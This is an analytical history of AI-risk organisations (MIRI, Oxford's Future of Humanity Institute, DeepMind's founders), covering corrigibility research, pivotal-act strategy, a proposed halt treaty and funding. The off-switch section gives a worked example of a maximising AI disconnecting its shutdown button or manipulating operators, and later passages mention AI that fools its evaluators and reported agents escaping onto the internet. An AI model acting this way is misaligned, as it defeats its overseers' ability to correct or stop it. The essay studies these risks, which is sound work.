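Engineers usually learn what is wrong with a design by building it and watching it fail. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected this method to stop working once an AI was strong enough to defeat its operators. A weaker AI gains nothing by resisting them, because it would lose, so it may behave well in every test whether or not it has the right goal. Those tests don't show how an AI will behave when it can win, and if its goal is wrong, the operators find out when they can no longer correct it. Because Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected a single dangerous attempt of this kind, they wanted a theory that explained in advance why a design would work.

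Nate Soares, who took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, explained the kind of theory he wanted by comparing alignment to chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by following every line of play to the end of the game. No real computer could do this, but Shannon had settled what a chess program should try to compute, and engineers could then look for shortcuts. Soares thought alignment had not reached this stage, because nobody at MIRI would have known what program to write even with an infinitely fast computer.

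MIRI called its search for the missing theory agent foundations. One branch dealt with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner that already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a real computer has to calculate a distant digit of pi. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published an algorithm, the logical inductor, that assigns sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time, though it is far too slow to use. They hoped that general problem-solving rests on a few simple principles that nobody has found yet, and that the algorithm was an idealised version of one. They didn't claim that brains or future AIs work this way in detail.

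Legg had warned in 2008 that people who worked on safety without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. Agent foundations research was very far from a concrete design.

### The problem of the off switch

A typical MIRI problem, and one of its simplest, concerns corrigibility. A corrigible AI cooperates when its operators try to correct it or shut it down, even if this gets in the way of its current goal. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors asked how to get this behaviour from a system that always takes the action with the highest expected score, when the only correction is a button that switches it off.

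Suppose such a system runs a factory. It scores 100 points for a full day's work and nothing if somebody stops it by pressing the button, which it estimates has a one in two chance of happening. Its expected score is 50 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disconnects it, which takes a little time and loses it one point, so it disconnects the button. Rewarding it for stopping doesn't solve the problem. If stopping after a press earned 200 points, the system would score highest by alarming its operators until they pressed the button.

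One of the co-authors, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed balancing the two outcomes exactly. When somebody presses the button, the system scores S + c, where S is its ordinary score for stopping and

c = (expected score if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses).

In the factory, S is 0 and c is 100, so the system's expected score is 100 points whether or not anybody presses the button. Disconnecting the button would still reduce the score by a point, so the system leaves it connected.

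If the wire to the button works loose by itself, repairing it would lose the system a point and gain it nothing, so the system doesn't repair it. If the system builds other machines to help with the work, fitting them with off switches also lowers its score for no gain. The operators end up with a machine that won't fight its off switch but has no reason to keep the switch working. The paper describes other flaws as well, and it offers no version that meets all its requirements.

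All this assumes a maximiser, which engineers may never build. But MIRI's researchers reasoned that if nobody could get the right behaviour from one button in a model world simple enough to describe completely, there was little reason to trust a much more complicated system just because it seemed to behave well.

### From a sovereign AI to a task AGI

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, described a sovereign AI that would act on humanity's considered wishes. By 2017 MIRI's leaders no longer wanted anyone's first AGI to attempt this. They set out a new plan in a strategy post that year, having worked backwards from a good long-run future. They asked how that future was most likely to come about, then asked the same about each answer until they arrived at something people could do now.

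MIRI argued that humanity needed a long stable period to work out what sort of future it wanted, because people in a hurry would probably make mistakes they couldn't undo. That stability was impossible while any developer might release a catastrophic AI, so somebody had to end the danger. MIRI expected this to take some powerful new technology, and thought AGI would arrive before anything else that could do the job. It therefore hoped that a careful project would build a task AGI to perform a "pivotal act", a small set of science and engineering jobs just sufficient to end the danger. Yudkowsky's usual example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI developers depend on. He didn't recommend this, but used it to indicate how powerful the system would have to be.

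Besides taking every other precaution, the developers were to give the system no more ability than it needed. Yudkowsky's standard example of a limited job was to make two strawberries identical down to their cells, put them on a plate, and do nothing else of consequence.

The main argument for a limited job was that time would be short. Once one group knew how to build AGI, others would follow within months or a few years. Nobody at MIRI expected to work out humanity's considered wishes that quickly, let alone get a machine to follow them reliably. They also thought a small error would do far more harm in a machine trying to implement human values than in one making strawberries.

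The limited job is not obviously easier. For a machine to do it "without undesirable side effects", somebody has to specify which effects are undesirable, whereas what an agent wants may have a short mathematical definition that a machine could apply to humans. Yudkowsky replied that humans don't have such tidy goals. He said developers would have to train the machine on people's judgements about familiar situations and hope that it extended them correctly to very strange ones, and that a clever machine can fool the people doing the judging. This is a good reply, but it also applies to judgements about side effects. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that a task AGI might be harder in some respects, but argued for it because time was short.

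The project that carried out the plan would need strong security, closed research, trustworthy leaders and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend a long time on safety. Its developers would have to know which problem each part of the system was working on, much as people who write secure software can explain why nobody can break in. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met these conditions. The institute's own role, at the start of the plan, was to find out which approaches to AGI were easiest to understand and align, and to share what it learned with the leading developers.

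A pivotal act is also an enormous use of power. The group that performs one decides that nobody else may build AGI, and it owns a machine that can enforce the decision. This is close to the control by a few that the founders had feared from the start. MIRI wanted to use the machine to settle as little as possible and leave the large questions to humanity afterwards. But nothing in the plan forces the operators to give up their power once the danger has passed, so the plan depends heavily on its requirement for trustworthy leaders.

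### The private research programme

MIRI started a second line of research in 2017 and was soon hiring programmers for it. Its mathematical work was going slowly, and its leaders now thought AGI more likely to arrive within a couple of decades. Neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, learn from data, and even their makers cannot explain most of what they do. Researchers in the new programme looked for other ways to build a capable system, which would let its builders understand it from the beginning.

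Soares announced this work in November 2018, along with a rule that results would stay inside MIRI by default. Staff would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares worried that understanding general problem-solving better might help people align an AGI but might also help them build one sooner. He also thought that researchers who had to ask whether each idea was safe to publish would start to avoid the most important ones. Keeping results internal would also save the time it takes to write for outsiders.

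These are reasonable concerns for somebody who believes that capabilities research brings a catastrophe closer. But with so little published, outsiders could hardly have told whether the programme was brilliant or worthless. Outside criticism is useful because researchers are bad at seeing their own mistakes, and Yudkowsky had once defended a fatal design for about six years. The rule removed most of that criticism just as MIRI was spending more than before. Its expenses reached $7.7 million in 2020, the highest figure MIRI (2025) reports for 2019 to 2024. At the end of 2022 it had eleven people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets. Around that time, a person who looked through its website to find out what it did found a workshop from 2018, some papers from 2015, and a few from 2020 and 2021.

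Yudkowsky also thought that publishing harmed research. In late 2021 he complained that researchers choose projects they know will succeed and produce a paper, which rules out the difficult work from the start. He still wanted to run machine-learning projects with people he trusted and never publish the results, but he didn't know how to set up a group that could do this.

### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. A colleague later said that, as he understood their view, the research was producing results, but too slowly to matter before somebody built AGI. Some of it continued on a smaller scale while the two men looked for a better plan.

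The institute deserves credit for admitting that its main project of the previous three years had failed. Few organisations do this, and one objection to its original plan had been that a small team might not notice its own failure. But because of the privacy rule, other researchers learned little about which ideas had failed or why.

No better plan appeared. In late 2021, in one of the conversations MIRI published to explain its views, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said that hard work alone would not get humanity out of it. He thought nearly everyone else in the field was avoiding the central problems.

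On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". It began, "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke. A colleague clarified, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and one of its answers were jokes, but that the pessimism was sincere and MIRI had not given up.

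The post was mostly about how to work on a problem one expects not to solve. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so raising the odds from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts for about as much as raising them from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. This let people find their work worthwhile without persuading themselves that it would probably succeed. He especially wanted to discourage researchers from assuming that the problem was easier than they really believed, because after a few such assumptions they would no longer be working on the real problem.

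Some readers objected that Yudkowsky was giving extreme odds without explaining what had changed his mind. He gave a much fuller explanation in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which has 43 numbered points. Much of the argument extends MIRI's old reason for doing theory first. Yudkowsky argued that if the leading developers refuse to build AGI, others will build it a little later as computing gets cheaper, so somebody has to stop them. An AI too weak to be dangerous can't do that. The developers must therefore train a system where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on it where a mistake could kill everyone, and they get only one try. They can't check its plans, which are too complicated for them, or determine its aims by examining its internal workings. He also argued that training a system to behave well doesn't determine what it ends up pursuing.

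Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied within weeks. He agreed with much of the list but thought Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Developers may have to get alignment right the first time it really matters, but that doesn't mean they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano expected weaker systems to fail in informative ways and to do useful alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky's argument is weakest here, because earlier experience would be useless only if the dangerous system differed from its predecessors in just the respects that matter.

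MIRI had been pessimistic before, though not uniformly. The *Financial Times* reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10 per cent for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he found people at some leading organisations cooperative and well informed. It fell again when he decided they were less well informed than he had thought.

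In 2021 a member of MIRI's staff surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked them how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five MIRI researchers answered 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. In 2022 he cited these answers to show that not everyone on the research team put humanity's chance of success below 5 per cent.

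They do show that, but not much more. Five people are too few to represent the team, and the survey's author warned that they might be gloomier or more hopeful than their colleagues. The question covers outcomes other than extinction and leaves out disasters in which an AI does exactly what a malicious owner wants. The five also disagree widely. An answer of 70 per cent implies a 30 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of failure, fifteen times the 2 per cent implied by an answer of 98 per cent.

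### Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023. In a January 2024 update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would now probably come before research. He wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the length of the halt as "a very long time".

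He gave both a loss and a gain of hope as reasons. MIRI's leaders had less hope than before that anyone would solve alignment in time. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. When most of MIRI's researchers were polled in autumn 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one person's forecast of 52. In a statement for a US Senate forum, Bourgon wrote that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment and that a solution might take generations of research.

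The gain was in public opinion. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, which produce developers' most capable models. His article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. Prominent scientists began to warn publicly of extinction, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened the Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom. Bourgon would not have predicted any of this at the start of the year.

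It showed that people were willing to listen, but not that governments would agree to stop. Bourgon himself wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan seemed even less likely to. If there was too little political will for a ban, he wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

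Yudkowsky and Soares went further, and thought that people of present-day intelligence should not attempt alignment at all, but should first find ways to make people more intelligent and leave the problem to those smarter people. Wei Dai had urged the institute in 2004 to prepare for this.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the new order of priorities, and MIRI printed her objections in a footnote to the update. She supported some short-term work on policy and communications but thought MIRI's real advantage was in research. She considered public messages built on philosophical arguments less urgent than technical evidence that would persuade government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories. She also thought somebody had to work out how to write safety standards that regulators could measure. She did not expect substantial regulation within one to three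 years, and thought MIRI would achieve more in that time by influencing the laboratories and the academic consensus.

One reader of the update questioned the loss of hope. By this reader's estimate, only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance supposed to carry light, because they all assumed that it made sense to speak of absolute rest. Their failure was weak evidence of how hard the problem was for someone who dropped that assumption. If MIRI's concepts were wrong, its lack of progress might be equally weak evidence of how hard alignment is. A member of MIRI's staff had partly made this case in 2022, wanting hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches and complaining that hardly anyone was doing so.

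This is a strong argument for funding more approaches but a weaker one against a halt. Nobody can plan when a researcher like Einstein will appear, and if AGI is about nine years away, the right idea might come too late.

Another reader worried that nobody would listen to MIRI's other warnings if it kept telling the public that alignment was extremely hard and the next few years then brought real progress, or what looked to most people like real progress. A member of staff answered that MIRI should say what it believed and that people should trust it less if it proved wrong. He added that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve alignment in time. The case for a halt therefore still depends on a technical forecast, though MIRI now does little of the technical research that might test it.

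### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They make the basic case for the danger, tell an illustrative story about how the disaster might happen, and then discuss what to do. One of their main points is that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) compares this to alchemy, because the companies are making something they don't understand.

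MIRI was deliberately blunt because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it believed that the public was tired of cautious messages and might respond to a plain one. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that this approach might put some people off, but that somebody had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds".

The book's title expresses more certainty than MIRI's own staff did in 2021, when three of the five who answered the survey gave probabilities of 70 per cent or less. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the book assumes that somebody builds superintelligence by roughly current methods, whereas the survey covered all futures, including those in which nobody builds it or methods improve. The researchers may also have become gloomier over the next four years. Even so, not everyone at MIRI shared the title's certainty in 2021, and some may not share it now.

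The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Its supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but reviewers were sharply divided. MIRI says that several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in the House in January 2026. None of this shows a change in policy, and MIRI admitted in its 2025 fundraising appeal that it was too early to judge the book's effect.

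### The draft agreement

MIRI set up a Technical Governance Team after its change of strategy. The team wrote a tentative treaty on how to enforce a halt, published it to accompany the book, and expanded it into a full draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computation anyone could use to train a model. Because these governments don't trust each other, inspectors would keep track of AI chips and check what their owners used them for.

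Verification is at least conceivable because training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which inspectors can count. Research is harder to monitor. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed limit would become less effective every year. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide. A government would have to watch scientists as well as data centres, which some people who accept the danger will find unacceptable.

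The team also compared four ways the world might govern AI. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. This follows naturally if one expects nobody to solve alignment in time, but someone more hopeful about research could rank the four differently.

### Money and work in 2026

MIRI's budget reflected the change in its work. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, which was normal for MIRI, and its middle projection for 2026 was $8 million. Of that, about $3.2 million was for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research was now mostly on governance, though MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Around seven people worked on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

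At the end of 2024, MIRI put off a planned fundraiser because it already had more than two years of reserves. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. About 350 donors, more than half of them new, gave $1.8 million, and $1.6 million in matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that two gifts in early 2026 more than covered the shortfall, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz alone gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors together, so MIRI's campaign to move the general public depends on very few people for its financial security.

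In an online discussion of the fundraiser, someone at MIRI conceded that outsiders had few useful past comparisons for judging the new plans, because the organisation meant to try things unlike anything it had done before. The main exception was the book, which cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that warns about extinction from AI. It also covers jobs, privacy and other subjects, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for those will stay for the warnings. MIRI's governance researchers wrote six papers for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and in the summer Scher and his colleagues ran a fellowship to recruit for the team. Other staff collected statements by Chinese officials to show that China might be willing to negotiate.

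In their September 2026 retrospective, Yudkowsky and colleagues added new evidence for their case, describing AI agents at OpenAI that had got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies in July. In a later memo for politicians, MIRI argued that agents would soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so nobody could count on being able to shut them down. MIRI had earlier treated the off switch as a problem for mathematicians.

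AI companies had also begun to talk about slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic supported giving the world a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, so that society and alignment research could catch up. MIRI welcomed this and asked its supporters to press their representatives for an international halt, which went much further than Anthropic's proposal. MIRI now states on its "About" page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and that the only reasonable response is to stop developing AI altogether until somebody has solved alignment.

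## The Future of Humanity Institute: studying the risk inside a university

Nick Bostrom shared much of Yudkowsky's fear, but he never tried to build an AI. The institute he founded at Oxford in 2005 produced papers, books, conferences and advice to governments. Its researchers tried to work out which dangers to humanity mattered most and what anyone could do about them.

### The argument that led to an institute

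In 2002 Bostrom published a survey of existential risks. A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, he explained why these risks deserved so much attention. Anders Sandberg (2024), who had worked at the institute almost from the start, summarises the argument in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The universe holds vast resources that a future civilisation could turn into good lives, so every year before people reach them is a waste. But a civilisation that destroys itself never reaches them, so anyone who wants the greatest possible total of good lives should care more about safety than speed.

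Suppose, for illustration, that the resources would last a billion years. Reaching them a million years late would waste a thousandth of their value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, a hundredth. A million-year delay would therefore be worth accepting in exchange for that reduction in risk. This reasoning holds only if possible people in the distant future count as much as people alive today, who would all be dead long before the delay ended.

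If small reductions in risk are worth so much, it is worth paying somebody to find out which risks are largest. Academic funders rarely pay for this work because they prefer prestigious subjects in established disciplines. Bostrom's money came from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing who thought that humanity faced a "make or break century". According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a history of the institute, Martin was "blown away" when he heard Bostrom talk about existential risk. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The institute received £1.3 million of his money between 2006 and 2012.

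### What Oxford was meant to supply

In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom recalled wanting "a little space" where people could work full-time on big questions. He looked for clever people willing to work without an established method. Sandberg, one of his first hires, also belonged to the Extropians, the futurists on whose mailing list Yudkowsky first mentioned paperclips.

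Oxford gave the institute's researchers respectability. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom wrote that the institute belonged there because its "unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule" in a place where people still wear academic gowns. A university could also give them time. Bostrom had estimated in the 1990s that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Most experts expected much slower progress, so anyone who started in 2005 could hope to have the basic ideas ready before companies and governments needed them.

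The protection was incomplete, because in its early years the institute's researchers still had to write papers that other academics would recognise as proper work. Only three researchers besides Bostrom were salaried. The European Union paid for their first major project, which was about the ethics of human enhancement. They published 40 journal papers in less than two years, but Sandberg admits they may have done a fair amount of this research to satisfy grants.

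The institute's wide range let its researchers compare risks that specialists usually study separately. Three of them used the age of the human species to estimate the risk of extinction from natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping them out in each century, the odds of lasting this long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower. Only a species that has survived can make this estimate, which could bias it, and the institute worked on correcting for that. The researchers concluded that people are probably a greater danger than nature, which is a good reason to study new technology rather than natural disasters.

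AI gradually became the institute's main subject. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired one technical safety researcher that year and another in 2012. In early 2013 *The Singularity Wars* described the institute's work as rivalling MIRI's and in some ways surpassing it.

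### Protective technologies first

In 2002 Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development: trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Someone may well invent a dangerous technology despite efforts to prevent it, but it will do less harm if a defence already exists.

Genetic engineering is a good example. As it gets cheaper, more people become able to create new pathogens. Researchers at the institute and elsewhere therefore argued for better methods of tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory it came from. These methods can deter attackers only once they exist, so developing them ten years after the dangerous tools spread would leave ten years in which attackers might get away with it. The same principle favours making progress on AI alignment before making AI systems more powerful.

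This approach is much less demanding than a ban, since nobody has to give up a technology for good, but people have to agree on which technologies are protective. When Bostrom argued for building superintelligence before nanotechnology, he was treating the most dangerous invention of all as a defence. Any AI company can make the same claim for its own product. The same piece of research can also advance both protective and dangerous technologies, as Soares worried at MIRI.

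### Knowledge that is dangerous to publish

Bostrom called true information that could do harm an "information hazard". For example, a paper on how to make a virus spread more easily might help vaccine designers, but it might also help someone who wants to start a pandemic. The institute's biosecurity team studied how to handle such cases, and its researchers advised other organisations on their policies.

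A secret is hard to keep when several groups know it, and Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called one reason for this the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning laboratories make the same discovery, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each has a one in ten chance of misjudging this, then the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent if they decide independently. The chance rises with the number of laboratories, even though none of them is reckless. The remedy is for each group to give weight to what the others think or, better, for all of them to set up an institution that decides jointly.

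Universities generally reward people for publishing, so secrecy was more awkward for an academic institute than for MIRI. Warnings can be hazardous too, since telling people that AI could bring enormous power may attract those who want it. Bostrom examined the case for and against openness in AI in a 2017 paper, after he had published his best-known warning, the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

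*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Most of its argument was familiar to people who had followed Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It combined the idea of an intelligence explosion with the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and concluded that people would have to learn how to control a superintelligence before building one. Even a well-intentioned goal may lead to what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the system achieves the goal in a way nobody wanted. Burden and colleagues give the example of an AI that solves world hunger by killing people when they get hungry.

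One of the best objections came from inside the institute. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, joined in 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people often have little need for a single system that pursues its own goals, because they could get most of the benefits from many AI services that each do a limited job. His argument develops Karnofsky's case for tools and fits how engineers prefer to work. It shows that superintelligence need not be an agent, but companies may still build agents if customers want them.

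Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Musk also gave the institute £1 million in 2015, through another organisation, for research on the threat from AI, according to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Funding did rise substantially after the book's success, as Sandberg says, but neural networks were also improving quickly during those years, which gave donors another reason to take AI seriously. Burden and colleagues say only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding.

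It is hard to show that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* led anyone to start a company. Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's conference in January 2011, where an early manuscript circulated, but he had co-founded DeepMind the year before. OpenAI began a year after the book came out, with Musk among its founders. Musk praised the book, but that does not show he would have stayed out of AI without it. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of a workshop held by the institute. These links show that the founders knew Bostrom's circle and its ideas, but they fall well short of showing that the book created the AI companies.

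### Growth and closure

As the money came in, the institute's researchers decided that a technical solution to alignment might not be enough, because developers could fail to use it. They had already modelled an AI race mathematically, and in 2017 Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance that became the institute's largest team. About 40 people worked at the institute shortly before the pandemic.

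The Faculty of Philosophy administered the institute and froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the faculty could not or would not process enough appointments. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

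Sandberg calls this "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the closing statement, in which the institute also blamed "administrative headwinds". Oxford told the student newspaper Cherwell that it had taken "the difficult decision" to close the institute. It thanked the researchers but gave no reason, so the only detailed account comes from the institute's side.

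Sandberg accepts some of the blame. He says he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and several times offended other parts of Oxford because they misjudged how their messages would sound. They also kept an informal way of working after the institute had outgrown it.

The scandals that other people have offered as an explanation broke after the freeze began in 2020, so they cannot have caused it. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of the closely related effective altruism movement, was arrested for fraud in late 2022. Soon afterwards, a racist email that Bostrom had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996 came to light, and the critic Linsey McGoey used it to attack the institute's claim to speak for humanity. Either scandal might have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts in 2023, but neither Oxford's statement nor Sandberg's report makes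 that connection.

### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Bostrom's next book, *Deep Utopia*, came out around the time the institute closed and asks how people could find meaning in life if everything went well. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks how long people should wait before building superintelligence, and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

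His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everybody keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is then when another year of research would save no more life than people would lose by waiting. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, then under his formula, the best launch date is a little over nine years away, when the chance of killing everyone would still be about 19 per cent.

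However, the formula greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay, so the best launch date would be later than it suggests. It gives people an average of 40 more years by using a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year from the start. In reality, most people die old, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year.

In more elaborate versions, Bostrom often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn most at that point because they could test the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He prefers that the leading developer use some of its lead to pause, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban might push the work into military programmes, and an international one might become permanent or require a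 dangerous amount of surveillance and control.

*Astronomical Waste* counts everybody who might ever live, while *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now, so their conclusions sound opposed. *Superintelligence* also took the wider view, from which it called reducing existential risk "our principal moral priority". In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing*, Bostrom says that he had planned to cover the wider view too but put it off, perhaps for good. A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently also his, says that he would not defend counting only living people as the correct view overall. His emphasis has moved towards the harm done by delay, but he hasn't withdrawn the older argument.

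Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagree about the facts. Under Bostrom's own model, it is best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it, and Yudkowsky thinks this is roughly humanity's situation.

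## DeepMind: building AGI under outside oversight

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build AGI, although he considered AI the greatest threat to humanity this century. He shared Yudkowsky's worry, but their 2008 exchange had shown that they disagreed about the order in which the work should be done. The three founders thought that people who understood the danger were the right ones to build AGI. They also wanted outsiders to supervise the result, and spent years trying to arrange this.

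### Legg's forecasts

Legg made his best-known forecast, an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, before DeepMind existed. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made it more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer reading Ray Kurzweil, and had never changed it. He went back to university in 2003 because of this forecast. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), won a prize named after the Singularity Institute.

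The thesis develops a mathematical definition of intelligence that Legg had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. An intelligent agent is one that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and its score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V,

a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth. A chess computer scores badly because it earns next to nothing outside chess. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program.

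The formula doesn't measure whether the reward is worth having, so a paperclip maximiser could score very well. Legg ended the thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He added that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity.

He then took a research post at University College London, where a lecture he gave in 2009 attracted Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy who had worked in video games. Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis, joined them the next year.

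In 2011 Legg answered a set of written questions for LessWrong, and people have misquoted him ever since. He was asked when he expected human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no war or disaster interfered and that politics and the economy developed favourably. He gave 2018 for a 10 per cent chance, 2028 for 50 per cent and 2050 for 90 per cent.

Legg was also asked how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". He said that this depended on the definition. He expected humanity to die out eventually, with technology playing some part, but saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He said he didn't know how likely the first was: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

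Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, assuming nothing terrible happened first. His other 50 per cent figure was the top of a very wide guess at the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI, if somebody built it badly. He did not combine the two into an even chance that AI would kill everyone by 2028.

His answer about the intelligence explosion matters more for what DeepMind did next. He suspected that the people who understood the first human-level AI would scale it up well beyond human ability, and that the machine would start to improve itself only after that. Progress from there might be very fast or impossible. If he was right, a team of humans would still be making the decisions at the most important moment, so it would matter a great deal who they were.

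Asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he thought abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". One reader replied that researchers could study AGI without building it. They could take a family of designs, check that the whole family was safe, and only then explore within it. This is a fair point, although nobody had a family of designs to study in this way.

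Legg also thought that too few people took the danger seriously, but he feared that warning people might make big companies and governments panic in secret, which might lead to an arms race.

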